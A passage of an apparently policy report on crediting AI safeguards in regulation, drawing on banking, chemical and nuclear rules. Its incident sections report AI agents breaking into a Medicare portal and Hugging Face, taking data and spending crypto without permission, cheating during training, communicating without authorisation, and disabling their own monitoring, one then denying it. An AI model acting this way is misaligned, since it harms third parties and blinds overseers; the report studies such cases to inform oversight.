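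Developers don't publish a RAND level for themselves. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that perhaps a few were starting level 4. In December 2026, the Financial Times, relying on two unnamed people, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If they are right, both companies can stop most criminals, or come close to it, but not a government determined to steal a model.

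Few companies could afford to defend against a foreign state on their own. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI laboratories' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the laboratories as a business decision.

Cathedral, a security start-up, said that in October 2026 its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access, said the agents had not reached model weights or source code, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

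Cathedral had reasons to make the breach sound serious. It sells security, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) notes its ties to Musk, who owns a rival AI developer. But Anthropic confirmed the main claim, that outsiders got into its business systems. The breach is weak evidence about the defences around the model weights, since it isn't clear that the agents tried to get past them. The agents did reach salary records and internal messages, which could help a thief work out who has access to the weights and who might take a bribe.

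Larger weights take longer to steal, which helps defenders. If the example model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up one terabyte. Copying them out at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, it takes about three months, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

A cap on how much data can leave a developer's network doesn't protect secrets that take up little data. RAND has extended its security framework to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build and train strong models. It lists 44 ways to attack them and considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A rival that stole these insights could train its own model without any of the original developer's safeguards, perhaps using so little compute that the model would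 fall below a legal threshold.

### Internal use

Employees could misuse a model that has few restrictions, and AI agents could go beyond their instructions. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal use of advanced models as well as public releases. California's law already covers some internal use, and the EU's covers it less clearly.

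On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The assigned task was harmless, so a classifier that screened only for dangerous requests would not have blocked it.

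OpenAI was slow to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It sent the report to a public tip-off inbox, where staff found it the next day. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. For comparison, California usually gives developers 15 days to report the incidents its law covers.

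By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of which occurred in May or June and came to light months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had never given it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, but it hasn't always done so promptly. It didn't confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and it argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That September it published six cases and introduced a formal reporting framework (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

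Agents have also weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed a program's monitoring and then told the user it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

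Two cases at OpenAI show that an agent can switch off monitoring during ordinary work, though they are too few to show that models tend to evade it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off. OpenAI did not count the two cases among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company thinks the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but has no "satisfying explanation". Monitoring that is switched off does not protect the public, whether the agent was trying to escape notice or only to finish its task.

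### Weaknesses in cryptography

Research inside a company can also produce dangerous knowledge. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

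The public had no access to these models, so public safeguards could not have prevented the discovery. The main hazard now is that the findings will leak. A mathematical weakness might take only a few pages to describe, and someone could photograph or memorise them.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The government asked the laboratories to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei writes that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

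Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that neither helps develop new attacks. A classifier on the commercial models could stop a customer from repeating the discovery, but it can't protect what the companies already know.

There is a good case for letting this research continue, because other laboratories could find the same weaknesses and early discovery gives defenders time. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. A regulator would do better to learn of such findings early and check who can see them than to discourage developers from looking for them.

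Officials already act on models that have no public users. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Harm during training and testing

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a model causing harm before release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. It cut off many of the training environments from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was.

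OpenAI then tested the hacking ability of one of these models, using fewer safeguards than in its public products to learn what the model could do. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

OpenAI later searched the training records for causes. It found that during one run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their tasks, and training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. The test itself made the problem worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

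The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, similarly explains that if an automated scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheat and makes the model more likely to cheat again. One of OpenAI's critical cases fits this pattern, because the automated grader did not consistently penalise the agent that took the hospital data.

How strong the evidence is depends on the claim:

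- That a model under test attacked another company is very well supported. The victim announced the attack independently, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research carried out their own investigation.
- The explanation is less certain. OpenAI writes only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what the model did later.
- Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, so 19 published cases suggest that serious misbehaviour is rare in any single run. But a search finds only what its monitors can recognise, and a developer that does billions of runs will meet even very rare behaviour.

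Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, escaped internal testing and hacked companies, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*. Counting cases is a poor way to compare developers, though. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, takes 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post, but this may only be because Anthropic had published more. Many of the public accounts also give too little detail to grade with confidence, and most of those cases probably come from real use, so they are weaker evidence about training.

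The attack is also a reason for caution about testing models without safeguards, since a model is most dangerous when its refusals are gone. But testers can leave the monitoring on. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it improved them knowing how the attack happened, so they may work less well against behaviour that nobody has seen before. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

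### Which duties a good classifier can ease

Some safeguards built for public deployment would therefore have helped inside OpenAI if the company had switched them on there. The matrix shows what each kind of safeguard does where it is usually used.

| Risk | Misuse classifiers and account checks | Refusal training | Security for weights and findings | Internal monitoring and isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
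| Misuse by the public | Large reduction | Some reduction | Stops attackers from avoiding the classifiers | None |
| Theft of weights | None | Little, since a thief can remove it | Large reduction | Some, by catching insiders and agents |
| Theft of dangerous findings | None | None | Large reduction if few people have access | Some, through access logs |
| Internal agents exceeding their instructions | None unless the developer also runs them internally | Little when the task looks harmless | Some, by limiting what agents can reach | Large reduction while it stays on |
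| Harm during training and testing | Usually not running | Often absent or removed for the test | Some, by limiting what agents can reach | Large reduction if it covers every run |

A developer with a strong misuse classifier has a fair claim to lighter duties on public misuse, such as fewer outside studies. The security duty has to stay, because the classifier can't protect anyone from a stolen copy of the model. Duties on internal use should also stay, since OpenAI's agents caused harm without a malicious customer.

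The case for relaxing incident reporting is even weaker. Reports alert the regulator to failed safeguards, and the Medicare case shows how long a developer that sets its own timetable can take to notify a victim. The duty to report should also cover harm caused by unreleased models, which California's reporting threshold did not cover in the Hugging Face case.

The developer also has to keep evaluating the model without its safeguards. Those results show what someone could do with a stolen copy and how dangerous the model could become as an agent inside the company. When the regulator requires these tests, it should also require isolation and monitoring, because the tests themselves could cause an accident.

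### Could security and internal controls earn their own credit?

A developer might accept all this but reply that its excellent security should also count. The earlier figures support that reply. With a classifier that blocks 99% of public misuse, the total expected harm was 7 units, 6 of them from theft. If better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%, the expected harm from theft falls to 1.5 units and the total to 2.5, a larger reduction than any improvement to the classifier could achieve.

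Nobody can measure the difference between a 2% and a 0.5% chance of theft. Red-teamers can try thousands of jailbreaks, but they can't imitate a foreign intelligence agency with secret tools. A year without a known theft could mean that security is good or that a theft went unnoticed. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't yet claim credit for stopping theft by states anyway.

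A developer with strong security should therefore get credit for it only under the security duty. If independent testers repeatedly fail to break into its systems, the regulator might inspect the developer once a year instead of twice, but the developer would still have to protect the weights to the same standard.

Internal controls are easier to test, since an auditor can plant misbehaviour and check whether the monitors catch it. But these controls do not fix the model's own faults. The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of an unreleased model in order to build new safeguards, and calls such controls a good extra layer. But he objects that the model will still break its restrictions to finish a task whenever it can.

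A regulator could give developers with good monitoring quicker permission to restart a paused training run, provided the agents can't switch the monitoring off and it covers every run. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring a large majority of its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs, but the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that its monitors didn't cover.

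## How banking, chemical and nuclear regulators credit safety measures

Banks, chemical companies and nuclear operators have asked regulators for decades to regulate them more lightly because of their safeguards. A bank wants to hold less capital against a loan because the borrower has pledged shares. A chemical company wants a lighter class because its chlorine tank is inside a building, and a reactor designer wants a smaller emergency zone because a small reactor can release less radiation. Each time, the regulator must decide which safety measures count, who checks them, and whether to set the class before or after counting them. Each field also has failures to learn from.

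### One loan under the Basel rules

A bank's capital is money from its owners that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks need, and countries then put them into law. Each loan has a risk weight that depends mainly on the borrower. The bank multiplies the loan by the weight and must hold at least 8% of the result as capital, before any extra buffers. A $10 million loan to a company at a 100% risk weight therefore requires at least $800,000 of capital.

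The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version that takes effect in November 2028, sets out how collateral and guarantees reduce that figure. Suppose the borrower pledges $6 million of shares from a main stock index. Their price may fall before the bank can sell them, so the bank must apply a discount, known as a haircut. The haircut for these shares is 20% if the bank would need ten business days to sell them. For ordinary secured loans the bank must assume 20 days, and the haircut grows with the square root of the time, so it rises to 20% × √2, or 28.3%. The shares then count for $4.3 million, and the bank needs capital against the other $5.7 million.

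The guaranteed part of a loan takes the guarantor's risk weight instead of the borrower's. Suppose a bank with a risk weight of 20% guarantees $6 million of a $10 million loan to a borrower with a weight of 100%. If the guarantee lasts as long as the loan, the risk-weighted amount is 6 × 20% + 4 × 100% = $5.2 million. A guarantee that ends before the loan does counts for less. If the loan has five years left and the guarantee has two, the amount treated as guaranteed falls from $6 million to 6 × (2 − 0.25) ÷ (5 − 0.25), or about $2.2 million.

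| Protection on the $10 million loan | Weighted amount | Minimum capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | $800,000 |
| $6 million of shares from a main index | $5.7 million | $456,000 |
| $6 million guarantee for the full five years | $5.2 million | $416,000 |
| The same guarantee with two years left | $8.2 million | $659,000 |
| $6 million of the borrower's own shares | $10 million | $800,000 |

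The borrower's own shares earn nothing because they would lose their value just when the bank needed to sell them.

The borrower's risk weight stays at 100% in every row, and the bank needs less capital only for the protected part of the loan. This is close to keeping an AI model's designation and reducing only the duties that its safeguards partly replace.

Basel also limits the credit. Under a simpler method that banks can choose instead, the protected part of a loan normally has a risk weight of at least 20%, however safe the collateral. The main exceptions are cash held at the lending bank and very safe government bonds valued at 20% below market price.

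### What makes protection count

A bank gets no capital relief for protection such as collateral or a guarantee unless the documents bind all parties and are enforceable in every relevant country. The bank must have lawyers confirm this and must keep checking that it remains true. It also needs the right to sell or seize collateral promptly after a default. A guarantee must be unconditional and name the loans it covers, and the guarantor must not be able to cancel it alone. The Basel Committee applies the same legal standards to banks that use their own risk models.

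A misuse classifier would fail the test on cancellation, because the developer can switch it off at any time. It could pass only if the developer were legally required to keep it running.

Several other Basel conditions would suit AI well:

- A bank can't count the same protection twice. If a loan's risk weight already reflects a guarantee, the bank gets no further relief for it. An AI regulator would make this mistake if it tested a model with its refusals on and then gave extra credit for refusal training.
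- The protection must not tend to fail along with the borrower. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another may have this problem, since a trick that fools one copy could fool both.
- Some banks buy a credit derivative, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The seller can't be the only one who decides whether a default has happened. Likewise, a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a jailbreak is serious.
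- Repeated trouble cuts the credit automatically. For some traded contracts, if a bank has more than two long disputes over collateral in six months, it must double the selling time it assumes for the next six. That raises the haircut by about 41%. A regulator could similarly reduce a developer's credit for six months after several late repairs.

None of these conditions requires an estimate of how likely the protection is to fail.

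### Banks' own estimates and the output floor

Many large banks use their own models, with their supervisors' approval, to estimate the risk of their loans. Lower estimates let a bank hold less capital, so it has an incentive to underestimate risk, much as a developer that tests its own classifier has an incentive to overstate how well it works.

In 2013 the Basel Committee compared 32 large international banks. Differences in what the banks owned explained up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights. Much of the rest came from how they measured risk. For the most extreme banks, those differences in method could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points. Supervisors had approved the banks' risk models, but that did not make the results comparable.

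In December 2017, the Committee agreed on a limit called the output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. Suppose the standardised total is $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, so its minimum capital is $5.8 billion instead of $4.8 billion. If its models gave $80 billion, the floor would have no effect.

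The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if the supervisor doesn't find the error. It also penalises a bank whose loans are as safe as its models estimate, and a bank at the floor has less reason to improve its models.

A regulator can't copy the percentage for AI, because a developer's duties can't be measured in a common unit. Waiving a quarter of them might mean dropping one outside study a year or dropping security for the model's weights. To cap safeguard credit, the regulator would have to name the duties that a developer always keeps. It could set numerical minimums for duties that can be counted, for example by letting four outside studies a year fall to three but no lower.

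### AIG and the danger of a shared guarantor

Protection that looks sound for each bank can be dangerous for all of them together, as the case of the American insurer AIG shows. At the end of 2007, one of its units had sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults, on $527 billion of assets. In its annual report for that year, AIG described about $379 billion of this as helping banks, mostly in Europe, to reduce the capital they had to hold.

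In September 2008 AIG ran short of cash, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. If AIG had failed, many banks would have lost the protection it had sold them at the same time, during a financial crisis, when raising new capital was hardest.

The main causes of AIG's collapse were its swaps on securities tied to American mortgages and losses in a business that lent out its securities. The swaps it sold for capital relief were a much larger group, but they did not cause the collapse. The case is good evidence that capital relief can make many firms depend on one provider. But because the government rescued AIG, nobody found out how the banks would have managed without it, so the case does little to show that this kind of protection fails when banks need it.

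Developers could depend on a shared provider too. If five companies license the same misuse classifier, a regulator might reasonably credit all five based on each company's tests. One universal jailbreak would then defeat the safeguards on five models in a day. The regulator needs to know which safeguards and testing firms its developers share, which it can't learn by judging each application separately.

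### How GE Capital lost its label

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial trouble could threaten the financial system. People usually call these companies "systemically important". In July 2013 the council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric.

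GE Capital then sold most of its business, cutting its assets by more than half. It also relied much less on short-term borrowing and stopped owning American banks. The council removed the label in June 2016 because the company's failure would now do less damage. Better safety measures at its old size would have been a much weaker argument for removal.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to GE Capital selling its businesses is removing a model's dangerous abilities or greatly reducing its reach. But GE Capital would have needed years to rebuild what it sold, while a developer that closes a public service but keeps the weights can reopen it in a day. A factory with a lighter air-pollution permit can similarly raise its output again. A fall in users is therefore a weaker reason to remove a designation than the sale of a business was.

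### Why a wall counts and a scrubber does not

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. According to EPA, to qualify for Program 1, the lightest class, an operator has to show that a worst-case release would not reach any place where the public might be. Whether a site qualifies therefore depends on which safety measures the operator may include in the worst case.

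According to EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*, the operator doesn't have to explain how the worst-case accident would happen. For most toxic gases, the operator assumes that everything in the largest vessel escapes within ten minutes. Under the rule's text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, only passive mitigation can lower the assumed release rate.

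J. J. Keller's *68.3 Definitions* gives the legal distinction between passive and active mitigation. Passive mitigation, such as a building or an earth bank around a tank, works without human, mechanical or other energy input. Active mitigation needs at least one of these inputs. An example is a scrubber, which uses pumps and chemicals to clean escaping gas.

Suppose a water-treatment plant keeps 2,000 pounds of chlorine in one container. The assumed release rate is 200 pounds a minute. If the container is inside a closed building, EPA's guidance lets the operator use 55% of that rate, or 110 pounds a minute. Adding a scrubber that removes 99% of the gas does not lower the assumed rate any further.

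EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* answers a question from a wastewater plant operator about a scrubber designed to keep any release from causing harm off site. EPA does not let the operator count the scrubber in the worst-case scenario. The operator can count it in the "alternative" scenarios, which are also required and describe more likely accidents. According to J. J. Keller, the scrubber counts there only if it can survive the event that caused the release and still work.

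Active systems have failed in serious accidents. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, the flare for burning off gas was out of service, and the scrubber did not contain the gas. At a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, flooding from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 disabled several layers of protection that might have looked independent. The flood knocked out the main and backup power, the plant lost its cooling, and chemicals caught fire.

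The rule makes an exception for one measure that depends on people. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* lets operators count a limit on how much they store in a vessel. If a company's procedures forbid filling a tank more than halfway, the assumed release halves. A quantity limit makes the hazard itself smaller, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a scrubber, but the credit is reliable only if employees follow the limit.

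Operators do the calculations themselves, so officials must be able to follow the work to check it. An operator can use a proprietary model of how gas spreads only if it gives the agency access to the model, and local emergency planners can ask how it differs from public ones. A developer that wants credit for a secret classifier should have to accept similar terms.

### Whether to assume that workers wear respirators

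EPA has changed its position more than once on whether to assume that workers wear protective equipment. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, it decides whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". If EPA finds that it does, it must regulate the chemical, so the finding works much like a designation. EPA is less likely to make that finding if it assumes that workers wear respirators.

Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* reports that EPA made assumptions about workplace protection for the first ten chemicals it assessed after Congress amended the law in 2016. EPA dropped the practice in 2021, according to *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA’s Risk Evaluation Process* (2024) by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. EPA made the change binding in its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024),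 then proposed in 2025 to consider evidence about protective equipment again.

In its comments on that proposal, AIHA (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that a workplace handling dangerous chemicals has no controls. By contrast, UCSF PRHE (2025), a research group at the University of California, San Francisco, wants EPA to prohibit any consideration of protective equipment in these evaluations.

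Suppose a worker's exposure is 100 without a respirator and 10 with one. A worker who wears it 90% of the time has an average exposure of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. Assuming constant use gives 10, about half the true figure, and assuming no use gives 100, more than five times the true figure. AIHA is right that assuming no use gives a poor estimate of what workers usually breathe in.

But EPA's power to require the respirators also depends on this estimate. In July 2026, EPA (2026) gave workplaces that use either of two solvents until 20 September 2027 to provide the respirators its rules require. If EPA had assumed that workers already had them, it might have found no unreasonable risk, and so had no basis under this law for requiring them. Crediting an AI model's safeguards raises the same circularity problem. The problem is less severe for chemicals, because a separate workplace-safety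 law also requires protective equipment, and voluntary programmes reward careful employers without changing the finding of risk.

The 2024 rule still applied in early 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene, Intends to Regulate 11 COUs* reports that EPA did not factor protective equipment into its conclusions on 1,3-butadiene, though the agency acknowledged that such equipment can reduce the risk. The law firm expected EPA to publish the replacement rule later that year.

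On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, another solvent, and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that EPA needs substantial evidence for its decisions and can't dismiss information in its records without strong justification. That probably makes it harder for EPA to defend an assumption that all workers protect themselves, or that none do. An AI regulator that refused to look at any evidence about safeguards could face a similar challenge if its law required decisions based on evidence of actual risk, but not if the law defined the class by capability alone.

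### Nuclear sites classed by what could escape

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is stricter than EPA when it classifies its own nuclear facilities, such as weapons laboratories. DOE's *Hazard Categories* bases each facility's category on the harm an unmitigated release could cause, meaning a release that no safety system reduces. Such a release could cause significant harm beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, elsewhere on the site at a Category 2 facility, and only close to the accident at a Category 3 facility.

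To categorize a nuclear facility, the contractor that runs it starts from how much radioactive material the facility holds. Filters and fire sprinklers don't lower the category, but they do appear in the "safety basis", the analysis of hazards and controls that contractors must prepare for facilities in all three categories. The European Commission treats misuse classifiers in much the same way under the AI Act.

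A few physical facts can change the category. DOE guidance covers the nature of the work, exemptions for sealed radioactive sources and certain shipping containers, and "segmentation", which means classifying parts of a facility separately. Suppose two buildings each hold 60% of the amount that would trigger a higher category, so together they exceed it. If no single accident could release material from both, the contractor can argue for classifying each building on its own.

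Segmentation seems similar to Anthropic's research on storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part of a model. The comparison works only if no single failure exposes both parts. A developer that keeps the part containing virology knowledge on the same network as the rest of the model doesn't meet this condition, because one thief could copy both.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, found that DOE allowed contractors to classify facilities using several documents, including its 1992 standard, the 2018 replacement, and a supplement with newer information on how much material escapes and what dose it gives. Two contractors with the same material could therefore reach different classifications. After the board's recommendation, DOE committed in 2022 to start the process of writing its standard into the regulations.

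Leaving safety measures out of a designation therefore doesn't make it simple or uniform. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness when laws differ on whether to count training done after the main run.

### Smaller emergency zones for small reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, lets safety features reduce one duty, emergency planning. A large reactor needs an emergency zone about 10 miles in radius, for which officials plan how to shelter or evacuate people. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) allows developers of small reactors, and of some other new designs, to justify a smaller zone.

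The developer calculates the area where a member of the public could receive more than 1 rem of radiation in the 96 hours after a release. An average American receives about that much from all sources in a year and a half. The calculation has to consider how likely each accident is, what it would release, how quickly it would develop, and the local weather. The zone covers the parts of that area where people would need prompt protection planned in advance.

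Halving the radius of an emergency planning zone from 10 miles to 5 reduces its area from about 314 square miles to 79. The NRC had already approved 5-mile zones for several small reactors, including one of 842 megawatts at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. Some new designs may need no zone beyond the plant's fence. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that this could apply to a planned plant with NuScale reactors. When the zone ends at the fence, local emergency crews no longer have to join radiation drills, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Provides Emergency Preparedness Flexibility for SMRs and Advanced Reactors* (2023).

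Even when a strong design greatly shrinks the emergency planning zone, the reactor still needs a licence and an emergency plan. The NRC reviews each developer's calculation and the accident analysis behind it.

Before the rule, small-reactor applicants had to request individual exemptions. The NRC acknowledges that this gave the public little opportunity to take part and made decisions hard to predict. The private letters that restricted and then released Fable 5 had the same faults. A published method shows other companies what they would have to prove.

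In 1993 the NRC's commissioners thought it too early to decide on emergency planning for advanced reactors. They kept the existing requirements and asked staff to develop criteria for simplifying them. The final rule came 30 years later. AI regulators can't wait that long, but they can follow the same order by agreeing on how to measure safety before reducing any duties.

Critics doubt that the calculations cover the worst accidents. Utility Dive reports two objections to the draft rule. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that even 10 miles was inadequate, given the radiation exposures near Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011. Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, objected that the draft ignored simultaneous accidents at several small reactors, although Fukushima had shown that one natural disaster can damage more than one reactor. The final rule does require developers to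 analyse hazards from neighbouring facilities that could disrupt their emergency plans, which partly addresses Baran's concern.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed extending this flexibility by making performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor, with zones tailored to each facility (NRC, 2026). The proposal did not seem to be final by late October, because Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026) describes a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order. That rule lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

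The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviewed NuScale's method for sizing its zone. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a rule announced in November narrows the committee's reviews to new designs and matters important to safety. The committee's chairman supports the change, and it may do little harm, since the least familiar reactors will still get a full review. But the NRC is proposing to give more credit for safety features while it reduces outside reviews. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to speed up approvals, so it should make outside testing a condition of the credit.

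### What carries over to AI

Most of these regulators classify the hazard first and then adjust a particular duty. When they let a safety measure affect the class, they usually require it to be physical and hard to remove. The main exceptions, EPA's storage limits and GE Capital's release, both involve making the hazard smaller.

AI safeguards fit these categories imperfectly:

| AI safeguard | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
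| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data | Storing less chlorine | Someone with the weights can train some of it back in |
| Refusal training | A wall around the tank | Users can talk the model round, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals |
| Misuse classifier | A scrubber | Attackers can search for requests it misses |
| Account checks | A procedure that limits how full a tank may be | Resellers can hide who the real users are |
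| Security for the weights | A sealed container | Thieves adapt to it, and a copied model can spread |

Whether a measure is active or passive isn't enough to decide how much credit it should get. Refusal training would count as passive on a literal reading because it needs no separate equipment, but it is much easier to defeat than a physical wall. A regulator should ask how much work it takes to defeat refusal training, as it would for filtered training data.

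The larger difference is that chemical and nuclear regulators can calculate how hazards will behave, because chlorine spreads according to known physics and radioactive material decays at a fixed rate. Engineers can also test a wall today and expect it to behave the same way in ten years. Bank supervisors have long records of share prices and defaults, so they can set a haircut of 20%. Nobody has comparable records for misuse classifiers, and developers often replace both the classifier and the model within months.

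AI safeguards also differ from a wall that contains chlorine because attackers look for gaps in a classifier and tell one another when they find them. In this respect AI is more like banking, where people change their behaviour in response to the rules. Banks had an incentive to choose the protection and the risk models that saved them the most capital. AIG's swaps and the wide spread in banks' estimates arose under rules that already set detailed conditions, so an AI regulator should expect developers to find the cheapest safeguards that earn credit.

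Given the missing data, it is safer for now to follow DOE and ignore safeguards when setting a model's class, because a mistake in the class affects every duty at once. The NRC's approach is better for individual duties, since it asks each developer to prove its case instead of assuming that all small reactors are safe. But a safety case for a classifier still relies on guesses about attackers, whereas an NRC reviewer can check a dose calculation against established physics.

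An AI regulator could adopt Basel's conditions more easily than its numbers. Even without knowing how often a safeguard fails, the regulator can require that the developer cannot cancel it alone, that nobody counts it twice, and that someone other than the developer judges its failures. It can't yet justify a fixed discount like Basel's 20% haircut or Canada's 15% deduction. To set one, it would need years of consistent reports on how often safeguards fail, how long repairs take and how much harm follows. This is another reason to keep incident reporting for developers that receive credit.

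## Whether lighter duties would reward good safeguards or invite gaming

If a developer's duties depend only on training compute, building a better misuse classifier does not reduce them. The developer may still build one to protect its reputation, but it pays for the classifier and loses some customers when the classifier wrongly refuses their requests. Lighter duties for good safeguards would give it something in return. But a regulator can only reward safeguards that pass a test, and a developer may find it cheaper to pass the test than to build safeguards that stop attackers.

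### The case for a reward

Besides rewarding careful developers, lighter duties could spread good safeguards, because when one company qualifies, its competitors can see what worked and have a reason to copy it. The regulator could also spend less time on companies with good records and more on the rest. EPA had similar hopes for Performance Track, a programme that gave sites with good environmental records lighter oversight from 2000 to 2009. It expected other sites to imitate the members, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007).

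For AI, supporters have mostly proposed protection from lawsuits as the reward. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that limited protection would encourage good practice without heavy regulation, but urges caution about who does the certifying. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan that Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned for, in which companies would volunteer for certification by an independent body and get some protection from liability in return.

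Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. As introduced, the bill let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the developer and anyone using it had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. (Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations.)

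The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for official verifiers. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

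Other proposals are less advanced:

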